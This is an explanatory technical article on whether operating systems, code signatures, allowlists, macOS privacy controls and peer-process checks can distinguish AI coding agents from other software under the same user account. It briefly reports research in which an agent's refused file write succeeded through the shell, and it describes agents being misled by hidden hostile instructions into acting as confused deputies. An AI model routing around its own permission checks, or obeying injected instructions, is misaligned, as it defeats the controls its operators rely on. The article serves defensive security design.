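# Telling AI agents apart from other software under the same user account

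## What an operating system knows about a program the user runs

An AI agent is a program through which a large language model acts on a computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The tools read and edit files, run commands and call web services. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI do this on a developer's own machine, alongside the editor, the browser and any saved passwords and keys.

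People start an agent the way they start any other program, and it runs under their account. The account is the identity that the operating system attaches to every running program (a process) and uses to decide what that process may do. An employer may want to give the agent a weaker cloud key than the employee holds, or to log its actions separately. Both require the operating system, or some other program on the machine, to tell the agent from everything else the employee runs. The designers of desktop operating systems mostly built accounts to separate the people sharing a machine rather than the programs one person runs.

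### From sign-in to file access

Unix systems, including Linux and macOS, identify an account by a number, the user ID. The sign-in program runs with full privileges. After verifying the password, it switches to the person's user ID and starts their shell or desktop, and programs started from there normally inherit that ID. A Unix process typically starts another program by making a copy of itself, which then replaces its own code with the new program's. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the copy inherits its parent's user and group IDs, and the real user ID, which determines who owns the process, stays the same when the code is replaced. A few special programs take on a different effective user ID, which determines permissions, when they start, but agents are not normally among them.

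The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* gives the rule for opening a file. Every file has an owner, a group and three sets of permission bits, and each set allows or refuses reading, writing and execution. If the effective user ID of the process matches the owner's ID, the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses the first set. If it doesn't, but one of the process's groups matches the file's group, the kernel uses the second set. Otherwise it uses the third. The superuser, which is the administrative account, bypasses the rule.

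Windows reaches the same result through a different mechanism. It identifies each account by a security identifier (SID), which processes carry in an access token. Microsoft's *What Are Access Tokens?* describes how a system component, the Local Security Authority, builds the token at sign-in from the SIDs of the user and the user's groups, and how every process that runs on the user's behalf gets a copy. Windows first starts the desktop shell with this token, and each program launched from the shell receives its parent's token by default, as Elastic's *Introduction to Windows tokens for security practitioners* explains. When a process tries to open a file, Windows checks the entries in the file's access-control list in order until the matching entries have granted everything requested or one of them denies part of it. Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* lists user accounts, group accounts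 and logon sessions as the things an entry can refer to, and does not list programs.

Both rules can be written as a function with few inputs:

decision = f(user and group IDs of the process; owner and permissions of the file; operation requested)

The operating system's file permission check uses the program's user ID and ignores its name, publisher and purpose. If a file in a user's home directory contains a cloud key and only its owner can read and write it, a text editor the user runs can open the file because its user ID matches the owner's. An AI agent can open it for the same reason, and so can a malicious package script, which is code that a software package's author supplied and that the package manager runs during installation. Tighter permissions do not help. If the user removes the owner's right to read the file, the editor can't read it either, and any of the three programs could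 restore that right because a file's owner may change its permissions.

Ambient authority is the usual term for rights that a program has simply because of the account it runs under, without presenting anything for the particular request. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) applies the term to credentials and permissions that are automatically available where an agent runs. Besides access to the account's files, a program gets environment variables, which are small named values, from the process that started it. Developers often keep keys in these variables. *Your coding agent has your keys*, a developer's blog post, follows one such key from the terminal where the developer set it, to the agent started there, to the test runner that the agent starts. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) attributes the same leak to agents that remove nothing from the environment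 before they start a child process.

A program does not always inherit the user's full rights. A Windows program can start another with a restricted token, which keeps the user's SID but carries fewer rights, as Microsoft's *Windows security model* explains. Windows also gives an administrator a weaker token for everyday programs. Delinea's *Securing Local AI Agents*, the documentation of a product that limits what programs on company computers may do, points out that this offers little protection when an administrator runs an agent, because the agent can get full rights through a single consent prompt. The user will probably approve it, having asked for the work. macOS goes further and can deny one app access to the Documents folder or the camera while the user keeps access. All of these measures limit what a program can do, but the program still runs under the user's account.

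### The agent as a process tree

When a developer types an agent's name into a terminal, the shell starts the client program, which sends the developer's request over the network to a model, usually in the provider's data centre. If the text the model returns contains a request to use a tool, the client carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. To run a test suite, the client starts a shell, which starts an interpreter, a general-purpose program such as Python or Node.js that runs code supplied by others. The client may also start MCP servers, helper programs that offer it tools through the Model Context Protocol.

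What the operating system has, then, is a process tree: the client, the programs it started, and those they started in turn, all with one user ID. The model, which is the part that makes it an agent, appears only as a network connection. (Some people run a model locally, in which case it is one more process under the same account.)

How recognisable an agent's process tree is depends on how the agent is packaged. According to Delinea's documentation, a desktop agent appears as a signed application, and a command-line agent appears as an executable file, often installed through a package manager. An agent written as a script appears as the interpreter, with "no distinct identity in process metadata", so an administrator has to match the interpreter along with the script's name and location. An agent in a container is hidden behind the container software. An agent packaged as an editor extension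 runs inside the editor, and Delinea's product cannot identify which extension is running.

Agents have their own permission systems, but the operating system generally does not benefit from them. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that the permission checks were in individual tools, not in the process. When the file-editing tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the shell. The experiments tested whether a boundary holds, not how often anyone gets past it in practice, and Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these agents also offer sandboxes, which confine the whole agent from outside. But a refusal inside the client is not passed to the kernel, which receives a request from a shell with the user's ID and applies the usual rule.

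Phone operating systems separate apps even when the same person runs them. Android normally assigns each app its own Unix user ID at installation, so apps are separated by the same rule that separates people on a shared server. iOS gets a similar result by confining each app to its own sandbox. An app must declare that it needs access to the contacts or the camera, and the user has to agree. Developers would find a desktop with these restrictions hard to work with, since editors, compilers, version-control programs and agents all need to work on the same files to be useful.

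### What "distinguish" can mean

Telling an agent apart from other programs can serve three purposes. Authorisation gives the agent something that other programs cannot have, such as a credential. Attribution records the agent's actions separately from the person's. Detection only establishes that the agent is there. A method that is good enough for detection may be far too weak for authorisation, because a missed detection leaves a gap in an inventory, whereas a mistake in authorisation can give a credential to an attacker.

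The user account is a poor basis for attributing actions to an agent. Windows lets administrators log attempts to open a file, but according to Microsoft's *Access control lists*, the entry that triggers the log names a trustee (an account or group), as a permission does. An administrator can therefore log what Alice's account opens, but can't request a log of only what her agent opens. The log may include the program's path, which helps if nobody has a reason to disguise it. Services outside the machine sometimes provide better attribution. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of the records left by agent-assisted software development, found that GitHub's audit log has a field for whether the actor is an AI agent, and that Claude Code by default adds a line to each commit (a saved change to the code) naming the model as co-author. Users can turn that line off in the settings, so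 such a label is reliable only if everyone who could remove it leaves it in place.

Detection is often easier, at least when the agent launches. BeyondTrust's *Using Endpoint Privilege Management with local AI agents* describes a product (EPM), similar to Delinea's, that can recognise an agent's executable by its publisher, file hash, version or path, and allow or block it. Once the agent is running, however, if it stays within the rights of a standard user, BeyondTrust writes that "EPM cannot distinguish it from normal user behavior". This limit concerns what the agent does, not whether its program is present. BeyondTrust sells the product to companies worried about agents and has a commercial reason to claim more, so the admission deserves some weight. Delinea makes much the same admission, and says it designed its product not to stop an agent that acts within the user's existing permissions.

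The answer also depends on the other software on the machine. In the honest setting, no other program tries to impersonate the agent or borrow its rights. Mistakes still happen, but a path, a process name or a label that the agent attaches to its own work is usually enough to identify it. In the hostile setting, a malicious program runs under the same account, with the user's ordinary rights but without administrator rights. It can read the same files, start the same programs and copy any label that consists only of text. A check is useful in this setting only if it relies on something that other code under the same account can't forge or borrow.

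*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that agents cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from malicious ones hidden in a web page or a file. An agent can therefore follow hostile instructions even when no other program is malicious. Identifying the agent does not prevent this, because a misled agent is still the agent and would pass even a perfect check.

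### The boundaries vendors undertake to defend

A security mechanism can be useful even if its maker doesn't promise that it will hold against an attacker. Microsoft makes this distinction in its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, revised in May 2026. By default, Microsoft issues a security update for a reported flaw only if the flaw is severe enough and violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature that Microsoft has undertaken to defend. A later version of Windows may address other flaws. Microsoft names ten boundaries and doesn't treat anything else as a boundary.

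The user boundary keeps one user from another's code and data, and the session boundary does the same between logon sessions of different users. Neither applies between two programs that one person runs in one session. The process boundary is meant to stop an "unauthorized" process from accessing or tampering with the code and data of another process. The criteria don't define "unauthorized", but *What is the default security descriptor?*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, suggests how to read it. The post decodes the access-control list that Windows attaches to new objects by default and concludes that "every user by default has full access to their own process." On this reading, a program that accesses or tampers with another program of the same user is normally authorised, and Microsoft does not promise to prevent it.

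One boundary on the list, the AppContainer sandbox, does separate a program from the rest of its user's software. A process inside it can reach only what its declared capabilities permit. Microsoft's stated goal is to prevent that process from tampering with what is outside the sandbox. The goal does not include keeping the user's other programs out, which an agent holding a secret would need.

Several features that do check individual programs are in a separate table of protections that Microsoft does not commit to fixing. They include AppLocker, which blocks programs that an administrator has not approved, and Controlled Folder Access, which keeps suspicious apps from changing chosen folders and is perhaps the nearest thing in Windows to a file permission for programs.

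Microsoft's experience with administrators may explain why it prefers separate accounts. For years an administrator's strong and weak tokens shared one profile (one set of files and settings), so a weak process could gain a strong process's rights by changing a setting the strong process later relied on. *Evolving the Windows User Model*, by a Microsoft engineer writing as spoofy (2025), describes a replacement, Administrator protection, which runs strong processes under a separate, hidden account with its own profile. Microsoft reports that the new design fully or partly blocked all but one of 79 known bypasses tested, though "partly" could include a wide range of results. The design also verifies the path of the program that requests the new logon, but spoofy counts this only as an extra precaution, since "process path checks are not enforceable security boundaries in Windows".

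### Five callers for one credential

Suppose that a developer's laptop holds a cloud credential, a key that lets anyone who presents it start servers and read data at a cloud provider. Requests for it can come from five sources:

1. a person at a terminal, who runs the cloud provider's command-line tool;
2. the signed agent, that is, the client program as its publisher released it, with a digital signature that vouches for the publisher;
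3. a script that the agent started, perhaps one that the model wrote a minute earlier;
4. a malicious install script that arrived with a software package;
5. that malicious script making the installed agent ask for the credential.

The developer presumably wants the person to get the key, the agent and its script to get a weaker one or none, and the malicious script to get nothing by either route. If the key is in an ordinary file, the account rule lets all five read it, and a log based on accounts shows the same user each time.

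It is not obvious what a better rule should be based on. When an agent runs the same cloud tool as the person, the process that opens the file differs only in what started it. The agent's script and a malicious install script may both appear as Node.js. Their ancestry may not separate them either, because coding agents install packages as part of their work, so the install script can be a descendant of the agent. When the malicious script works through the agent, the request comes from the genuine agent program, which has a valid signature. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate rights has led it to use them on their behalf.

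## Code signatures and allowlists

The account rule does not consider which program is running. A code signature can identify the program. It is cryptographic data that a publisher attaches to a program so that others can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Administrators use signatures, along with simpler marks such as a file's location, to write allowlists, which are lists of the only programs that may run or may receive something. An allowlist can treat an agent and a text editor differently even though the same person runs both.

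### What a signature binds together

Code signing starts with a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short value called a hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. The publisher uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a recognised authority links that key to the publisher's name.

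Apple's *TN3126*, a technical note for developers, describes how Apple's systems combine the two:

1. The signing tool divides the program's code into pages (4,096 bytes each in Apple's example) and hashes every page.
2. It also hashes the app's information file, its resources (the images, scripts and other files that come with the code) and its entitlements, which are special rights the program claims.
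3. It puts these hashes into a structure called the code directory, along with the program's identifier.
4. It signs the code directory with the publisher's private key and attaches the result to the program.

The hash of the code directory, or cdhash, identifies one exact build. In simplified form, with H for the hash function:

cdhash = H(identifier, H(page 0), …, H(page n), H(information file), H(resources), H(entitlements))

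If someone changes a byte of the program, the hash of the page containing that byte no longer matches the one in the code directory. If they also update the hash in the code directory, the publisher's signature on the directory is no longer valid.

Every new release has a new cdhash, so macOS needs another way to recognise version 2 as the same program as version 1. It uses a designated requirement, which Apple's *Applying Code Requirements* defines as the criteria for deciding whether signed code is the same code the verifier has seen before. Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature* gives the Mail app as an example. Its requirement might be that Apple signed the program and that its identifier is the one for Mail. A completely rewritten Mail would still satisfy this, and nobody else's program could. For software from other companies, the requirement typically has this form:

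valid signature AND certificate issued through Apple AND identifier = X AND Team ID = Y

The Team ID is a ten-character code that Apple generates for each developer team and writes into the team's certificates. Identifying an agent by its signature depends mostly on the Team ID, because the signer is free to choose the code signing identifier. In *Code Signing Identifiers Explained*, Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, warns makers of security products that malicious code can carry any identifier, including one that looks like Apple's, and recommends checking the designated requirement instead. An attacker can easily give a program the same identifier as an agent, but would need the agent publisher's private key to give it the same Team ID.

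An ad hoc signature has no certificate behind it, so it doesn't name a publisher. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of code signing on Macs* (2025) calls it a weak form of identification at best. Macs with Apple's own processors refuse to run unsigned native code, but the build tools add an ad hoc signature automatically, so code can meet this requirement without identifying its publisher. Apple is stricter on iPhones, where it requires all executable code to be signed with a certificate it has issued.

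macOS does not verify the whole program every time it starts. Gatekeeper, introduced in 2012, checks the signing identity and integrity of an app on its first run if the file carries a quarantine mark, which browsers add to downloads and command-line tools generally don't. After that, the kernel may check each page against its hash as it loads the page into memory. According to Apple's note, it does so by default only for programs that have opted into a set of protections called the hardened runtime. Scripts inside an app get less attention. Their hashes are in the signature, but North Pole Security's *Protect Application Script Files from Tampering* (2026) points out that macOS doesn't always recheck them after installation. (Altering a signed program while it runs is a different attack, which belongs with what malicious code in the session can do.)

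### Windows and Linux

The Windows format is called Authenticode. The signing tool hashes the executable, leaving out a checksum field and the area where the signature will go, and signs the hash. The result contains the publisher's certificate and usually a timestamp, which keeps the signature valid after the certificate expires. Windows doesn't require ordinary programs to be signed, but it shows the publisher's name in some prompts and uses the signature to decide whether to warn about a download.

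Administrators have to set up enforcement themselves. AppLocker checks a program when a user starts it, and its rules can apply to particular users or groups. App Control for Business applies to the whole machine and checks libraries and drivers as well as programs. Both accept rules based on publisher, file hash or path. A publisher rule can also name the product and a minimum version, which lets an administrator exclude old releases with known flaws.

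Authenticode's hash omits the signature area, and attackers have exploited this gap. *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), by a former Microsoft product manager responsible for Authenticode around 2001, describes two remote-support products that attackers used to take over computers. ScreenConnect kept its control server's address in a part of the signature area that the hash does not cover, so attackers could change the address without invalidating the maker's signature. Atera, which makes the other product, let anyone with an email address register for a trial and receive an installer that Atera had tied to their account and signed. The attackers did not steal a key or break any cryptography in either case. According to the same post, Microsoft fixed a flaw in 2013 that let people add content to signed executables without invalidating the signature,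 but made the stricter check optional to avoid breaking existing software. Microsoft confirmed in 2022 that the check would stay optional.

Linux distributions sign their packages, and the package manager verifies the signatures during installation and updates. By default, the kernel runs any file that has execute permission without checking for a signature. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture can add a check that compares a file with a stored hash or signature before it runs, and fapolicyd, a service available on Red Hat's systems, can block programs that did not come from an installed package. Someone has to enable these tools, write a policy and keep the list of trusted files up to date, which is rarely worth the effort on developers' own machines. On a typical Linux laptop, a program's code identity is therefore its file path and any hash that an inventory tool computes.

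### One allowlist and three agents

Suppose an employer wants to approve three agents on its laptops and block all others. The first is a signed native program. The second is a package of JavaScript files run by Node.js. The third is a short Python script that an employee wrote to send requests to a model and carry out the instructions it returns.

Allowlisting the native agent is straightforward. Anthropic's *System requirements*, in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, lists a macOS build signed by "Anthropic PBC" and notarised by Apple (Apple has scanned it for malicious components), and a Windows build signed by "Anthropic, PBC". When the employee starts the agent, the allowlisting system verifies the signature and lets the program run if the publisher is on the list. A rule that names only the publisher also allows everything else that publisher signs, so a careful administrator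 adds the product name or the identifier.

When the JavaScript agent starts, the executable that runs is Node.js. The hash and path are the interpreter's, and any signature belongs to whoever built it. Node.js reads the agent's own files only after the allowlist check. Allowing Node.js therefore admits every JavaScript program on the machine, including package install scripts, while blocking it stops a good deal of ordinary development work. BeyondTrust acknowledges that its own product can't always tell scripted agents apart when they share a runtime, and advises customers to install the agents in stable, well-defined locations and write rules for those paths.

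The Python script has the same problem, and fewer features to identify it by. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, points out that a script of a few dozen lines has no installer, so an inventory of installed products will not contain it. It also has no publisher. An employee can rename it, copy it to another folder or edit it between runs, and the executable the system checks is still Python.

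The three kinds of rule fail in different places:

| Rule based on | Signed native agent | Agent package run by Node.js | Python script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Keeps working across updates | Admits every JavaScript program | Admits every Python program, if the interpreter has a publisher's signature |
| File hash | Needs a new entry for every release | Changes when Node.js updates, not when the agent does | Changes when Python updates, not when the script does |
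| Path | Keeps working while the location stays the same | Covers the interpreter, unless the product can also match the package folder | Covers the interpreter, unless the product can also match the script's location |

If the native agent updates weekly, hash rules need 52 new entries a year for each platform, and old and new entries have to coexist until every laptop has updated. Updates may come more often than that. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 2.1.113 of Claude Code on 17 April and version 2.1.114 on 18 April. Anthropic publishes SHA-256 checksums for each release, so an administrator could automate the work. On Windows, however, AppLocker and App Control use the Authenticode hash, which omits the signature area and so differs from an ordinary checksum of the file. Installing through a channel that doesn't update by itself also helps, because the employer can then approve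 a version before rolling it out. Anthropic notes that WinGet, the Windows package manager, works this way. Hash rules have the advantage over the alternatives of admitting only the exact build that somebody examined.

A publisher rule needs almost no maintenance when the agent updates, but it means the employer approves in advance whatever the publisher signs next, including a release with a serious flaw or one built after an intruder got into the publisher's systems.

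Path rules also take little effort, but their protection depends on who can write to the folder. If only administrators can, the path is a fair substitute for an identity. If the user can, any program running under the user's account can put its own file there. By default, App Control checks that only administrators can write to a location named in a path rule. AppLocker does not, so the administrator has to remember to check. Agents often install into folders that the user can write to. *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a post by drewolbrich on Apple's developer forum, shows the path of the Claude agent that comes with Apple's Xcode development environment. The agent is in the user's own Library folder, and its path contains the version number 26.3, so a path rule would also need a wildcard.

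An agent's packaging can change without the administrator's involvement. Version 2.1.113 is also the release in which Claude Code's command-line client began to start a native program instead of bundled JavaScript. On a machine that had used the JavaScript version, the update replaced an interpreter with a program signed by Anthropic. This helps allowlisting, and if other makers follow, fewer commercial agents will run anonymously under an interpreter, though homemade scripts still will.

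Some products check the script as well as the interpreter. Windows does this for PowerShell and its older built-in script hosts, which check each script with the system before running it. The standard builds of Python and Node.js generally don't. Kaspersky's *Supported script interpreters for Execution prevention* (2024) lists the interpreters whose scripts one security product can block. The list includes Python, Perl, Ruby and several shells at fixed locations, but not Node.js. Even if script checks covered every interpreter, they would miss some of the code that agents run, because a coding agent often passes a few lines straight to an interpreter without saving them to a file.

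### When a signed agent starts a shell

A program's user ID passes to the programs it starts, but its code signature does not. On a Mac, the shell that Claude Code starts carries Apple's signature, and an interpreter started from that shell carries its builder's signature, if any. Anthropic's signature covers only the client at the top of the process tree, while most of the work an employer might want to limit or record happens in the processes below it.

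Allowlists still apply to each of these programs as it starts. If the agent downloads an unknown native program and tries to run it, the system blocks it, just as it would for the user. Any developer's allowlist, however, includes shells, compilers and interpreters, so the agent can use them to do whatever they can do. BeyondTrust's product can also restrict which programs an approved agent may start. But a coding agent that can't start a shell is nearly useless, and a running shell can usually start everything the restriction was meant to exclude, unless the product applies the restriction to the whole process tree.

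Strict allowlists also cause a problem that mainly affects developers. Each time the agent compiles a program, it creates a new file that is unsigned and not on any allowlist, so a strict allowlist blocks it from running. The usual remedy is to exempt the build folders, but every program under the account can write to them.

### How macOS ties a permission to a program

Apple's Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the privacy system in macOS, is the most developed case of a desktop system giving one user's programs different rights to files. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) describes how it worked in macOS 26.4, which predates the current macOS 27. When an app asks for the contents of a protected folder, or opens a file there for reading, a system service called sandboxd intercepts the request and passes it to TCC. TCC looks for a general approval called Full Disk Access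 before it checks for approvals for the particular folder, according to a later article in the same series. It also checks the app's signature, then tells sandboxd whether to allow the request.

The approval has to carry over to updates but not to impostors, and the designated requirement achieves both. In *Why does my app lose Screen Recording permission after updating (adhoc signature)?*, a developer on Apple's forum reported that version 1.0.0 of an app had permission to record the screen, but version 1.1.0 had to ask again. Quinn answered that macOS tracks code by its designated requirement, and that code with an ad hoc signature doesn't have a stable one, so the system can't tell that the new version is the same program. An agent that its publisher signs with an Apple-issued certificate can therefore keep its permissions when it updates, while one built at home or installed from a source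 that signs ad hoc may have to ask again each time.

Interpreters also cause trouble. Michael Tsai's *Terminal and Full Disk Access* (2022), a collection of comments by Mac developers, quotes Quinn as saying that the system can't distinguish file operations done by an interpreter from those done by the script. If the user gives Python access to the Desktop folder so that one script can tidy it, every other Python script gets the same access. Quinn suggests packaging the script as a standalone program that macOS can track, which is easy for some scripting languages but not for shell scripts.

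Command-line programs have no windows of their own, and TCC looks for an app that is responsible for them. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), TCC traces the chain of calls upwards until it reaches an app. For commands that a person runs in Terminal, that app is Terminal, and its permissions apply. Qt's *The curious case of the responsible process* shows this with a small calendar app. When a developer opens the app from the Finder, macOS asks whether the app may use the calendar, but when the developer starts it from a terminal program, macOS asks about the terminal program instead.

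Quinn reproduced the rule in *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, another forum exchange. On macOS 15.7.1, Quinn gave a test app permission to monitor keyboard and mouse input, and a child process of the app could then monitor input without a new prompt. But the developer who started the exchange reported that a Python program started by their own app did not get the app's permissions. Quinn acknowledged that a child process can break the chain and that macOS sometimes doesn't follow it as one would expect. Apple has not published the full rule, and in *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, Quinn declined to describe the implementation because it is "both complex and subject to change". Any limits on an agent that rely on this mechanism therefore need to be tested on each new version of macOS.

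### An agent started from Terminal

Suppose a developer starts a signed agent in Terminal and asks it to summarise some files in the Documents folder. macOS normally checks whether Terminal has access to that folder and doesn't use the agent's own signature in the decision. If Terminal has access, the agent can normally read the files without a prompt. If it doesn't, macOS asks the developer whether to give Terminal access. The developer wants the summary and agrees, and from then on the approval covers every command run in Terminal, including other agents, the scripts they write, and any install script that arrives with a package.

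Many developers have gone further and given Terminal Full Disk Access because the prompts are tiresome. The Eclectic Light Company advises leaving it on no longer than necessary, since any flawed or malicious command-line tool run in Terminal gets the same access. Jeff Johnson, a developer whom Tsai quotes, argues that other apps can use this access too. Any app outside Apple's app sandbox can open a script in Terminal, and the script runs with Terminal's permissions rather than the app's. A malicious app can therefore use any permissions that Terminal has and it lacks, without exploiting a flaw. John Daniel, whom Tsai also quotes, objected in the comments that Terminal has Full Disk Access only if the user turns it on. That is true, but developers have a reason to do so.

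How the user starts an agent can therefore matter more than which agent it is. On drewolbrich's Mac, by contrast, TCC had recorded decisions for the Claude agent in Xcode separately from Xcode's own, under the path of the agent's executable. The user had accidentally denied the agent access to the Desktop folder, while Xcode's ordinary Claude assistant could still read files there. So macOS can keep an agent's file permissions separate from its host's. The separation was of little use here, because the agent didn't appear in the settings window where the user might have changed the decision.

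The same mechanism complicates central management. BeyondTrust recommends that administrators use Apple's management profiles to deny AI tools access to sensitive folders. This is sensible for an app with its own window, but an agent in Terminal is likely to be governed by Terminal's rule. Denying Terminal access would block the developer as well as the agent.

TCC is more useful for keeping records. Log extracts in The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* (2018) show both the command that requested access and the app responsible for it. If an agent opens a protected file itself, a reader could use such a log to distinguish its access from that of other programs in the same Terminal. If the agent uses an ordinary command to read the file, the log shows that command.

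TCC also protects only certain locations. The Eclectic Light Company found no complete official list of them, but the usual ones are the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, network and removable volumes, and backups. TCC controls reading in these places, while ordinary permission bits control writing. Cloud providers' command-line tools usually keep their credentials in a hidden folder directly inside the home folder, which is not one of these locations, so TCC would typically not be involved when a program reads the key on the developer's laptop.

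Apple has started to protect the data of individual apps. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that macOS now blocks an app from opening the private data folder of another developer team's app. Earlier versions asked the user, who can still allow access in the settings. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports a second, undocumented change in macOS 27, which protects the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps that run outside the app sandbox. Terminal could not open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. These rules come closer than anything else in this section to keeping one program's files from the user's other programs. However, they depend on Apple's choice of apps, and a user who edits Firefox's files by hand complained soon after the report that he or she could find no way to opt out.

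### What allowlists are good for

Despite the gaps, an allowlist blocks a lot of unwanted software. Malware often arrives as a native program that nobody on the machine has run before, and a well-kept list blocks it even though the user's account has permission to run it. The list also blocks packaged agents that the employer has not approved. Where no other program has a reason to pose as the agent, a publisher's signature is the most convenient reliable way to identify a packaged agent. It still identifies the agent after updates and renaming, and an inventory based on signatures will rarely confuse one product with another. An employer who wants to know which laptops have Claude Code, or to keep it off all of them, needs little more, provided that the agent comes as a separate program and developer tools cannot be used to bypass the list.

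A signature doesn't describe the instructions a program will follow. In the ScreenConnect case, a few bytes of configuration determined which of two parties controlled the same signed program. This limitation matters much more for agents, because their whole purpose is to follow outside instructions. The text that directs a signed agent comes from the model, the user, the project's files and the web pages it reads, and none of it is in the code directory. Canale and Soulis note that most agents also let the user redirect them to another model service by setting a single environment variable, which the signature doesn't cover either.

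A rule that recognises programs by publisher works for only some of the five callers. It can give the signed agent a weaker key, or none, as long as the agent opens the credential itself. If the agent starts the cloud provider's tool instead, the rule identifies the same publisher as when the person uses that tool. Some of these tools are Python programs, and for those it identifies only the interpreter. When Node.js runs both the agent's script and the malicious install script, the rule can't tell them apart. The allowlist would stop the malicious script only later, if it tried to start an unknown native program. If the malicious script makes a request through the installed agent, the rule treats it like any other request from that agent.

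## Checking the program at the other end of a local connection

An allowlist checks a program when it starts, but an agent may not need the developer's cloud key until an hour later. One way to control access at that point is to move the key out of its file and into a credential broker, a program that holds secrets and either uses them on behalf of other programs or releases them after a check. Programs contact the broker over a local connection, a channel between processes on one machine, which is usually a Unix domain socket on Linux and macOS or a named pipe on Windows. The broker can query the operating system to identify the process at the other end and then decide whether to trust it. This is called a peer-process check.

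### The check step by step

A complete check has six steps:

1. The broker accepts a connection.
2. It asks the kernel for the peer's credentials, meaning its account and, usually, its process ID (PID), the number that identifies a running process.
3. It uses the PID to find the process.
4. It finds the executable that the process is running.
5. It verifies the executable's signature against a requirement, such as a particular publisher and program name.
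6. If the signature meets the requirement, it authorises the request or gives out a credential meant for that program.

In short:

allow = account(peer) is permitted AND program(process(PID)) meets the requirement AND policy permits the request

Step 2 uses information from the kernel because a client can give a false name. Thrum, a service that lets AI agents on one machine exchange messages, used to rely on names that clients supplied. According to Thrum's *Local Security Model*, any program running under the user's account could then give another agent's name and delete that agent's entire message history.

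### What the kernel reports

Kernels began to offer peer credentials so that services could tell people apart. Bernstein's *Secure interprocess communication* gives the example of a service that accepts files from local users and has to know which user submitted each one. It proposes a function that returns the peer's effective user and group IDs. macOS and several BSD systems provide this function, and Linux has an equivalent, SO_PEERCRED, which also returns the PID. Fedora's *Authentication and Authorization* points out that these interfaces work without the peer's cooperation, so a program cannot misreport its account. However, the credentials are a snapshot from when the peer connected, according to the Linux manual, quoted in the documentation of *peercred* (2025).

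macOS can return the peer's PID through a separate option. It also has audit tokens, which the kernel attaches to messages in Apple's own system for communication between processes. An audit token contains the account, the PID and a version number. The version number changes when a different process gets the same PID, and also when a process replaces its program with another one. A broker can pass the token to Apple's code-signing functions and check the sender against the kind of requirement that macOS uses to recognise an app after an update.

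On Windows, a named pipe server can request the client's process ID. The source code of *kanade-agent 0.43.69* shows the usual next steps, in which the service opens that process, reads its access token, and gets the user's security identifier and session number from it. A server can also examine the client's token through the pipe itself, without the process ID. The networking software company Tailscale connects its Windows client in a way that allows this. With both methods, the token identifies the account and session, but the server still has to identify the program.

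Some local tools listen on a network port that only programs on the same machine can reach. The source code of *inferd-daemon 0.2.3*, a service that runs models locally, notes that the kernel does not verify the caller's identity on such a connection. The service receives only a network address, which is the same for every program on the machine. Checking which process is calling therefore requires a socket or a pipe instead.

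### When the peer changes during the check

The steps take time, and the peer may change before the broker finishes. Let t0 be the moment the peer connects, t1 the moment the broker finds the process, and t2 the moment it reads the executable. The result is reliable only if both of these hold:

process with this PID at t0 = process with this PID at t1

program of that process at t0 = program of that process at t2

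PID reuse breaks the first condition. When a process ends, its number becomes available again. An attacker's process can connect, hand the open connection to a second process and exit. If a trusted program then receives the old number, the broker examines that program while still talking to the attacker. Linux traditionally limits PIDs to 32,768, so a program that starts 1,000 processes a second would go through them all in about 33 seconds. Many current systems allow about 4.2 million, which raises the time to 70 minutes at the same rate but doesn't rule out the attack.

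Linux 6.5 added a better tool, the socket option SO_PEERPIDFD, which returns a pidfd for the peer. A pidfd is a file descriptor (the handle a process uses for an open file or connection) that refers to a particular process rather than to a process number (PID). The broker can look up the executable through the PID and then use the pidfd to confirm that the original process still exists. If it does, the kernel can't have given its PID to another process in the meantime. The same kernel change (Miller, *Merge branch 'SCM_PIDFD-SCM_PEERPIDFD'*) also lets a program attach a pidfd to an individual message.

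D-Bus, the message system that most Linux desktops use, has adopted the option. Its developers' *Use PID FD if available from SO_PEERPIDFD, and return it via GetConnectionCredentials()* gives impersonation through reused PIDs as the reason. On older kernels, D-Bus opens a pidfd from the bare number but uses it only internally, because the number may have been reassigned before D-Bus opened the pidfd. The first version of the kernel option also returned an error if the peer had already exited. A later change, which Brauner describes in *Merge patch series "net, pidfs"*, lets a service get a pidfd even then, which helps with logging requests from short-lived commands. Developers have to rewrite older software to benefit from any of this, and the slides for *PID FDs* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024) urge them to switch to the pidfd versions of the functions they use.

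The problem also occurs on Windows. An open handle to a process keeps its ID from being reused there, so the server should open the process as soon as it has the ID. Chromium's *[remoting] Fix PID-reuse TOCTOU in IsTrustedMojoEndpoint* fixes a check on named-pipe clients this way. A reviewer found that the fix created a new weakness. If a client disconnected right away, the server would wait three seconds before accepting another, so a malicious local user could keep it busy indefinitely. The reviewer proposed dropping the failed connection and listening again immediately.

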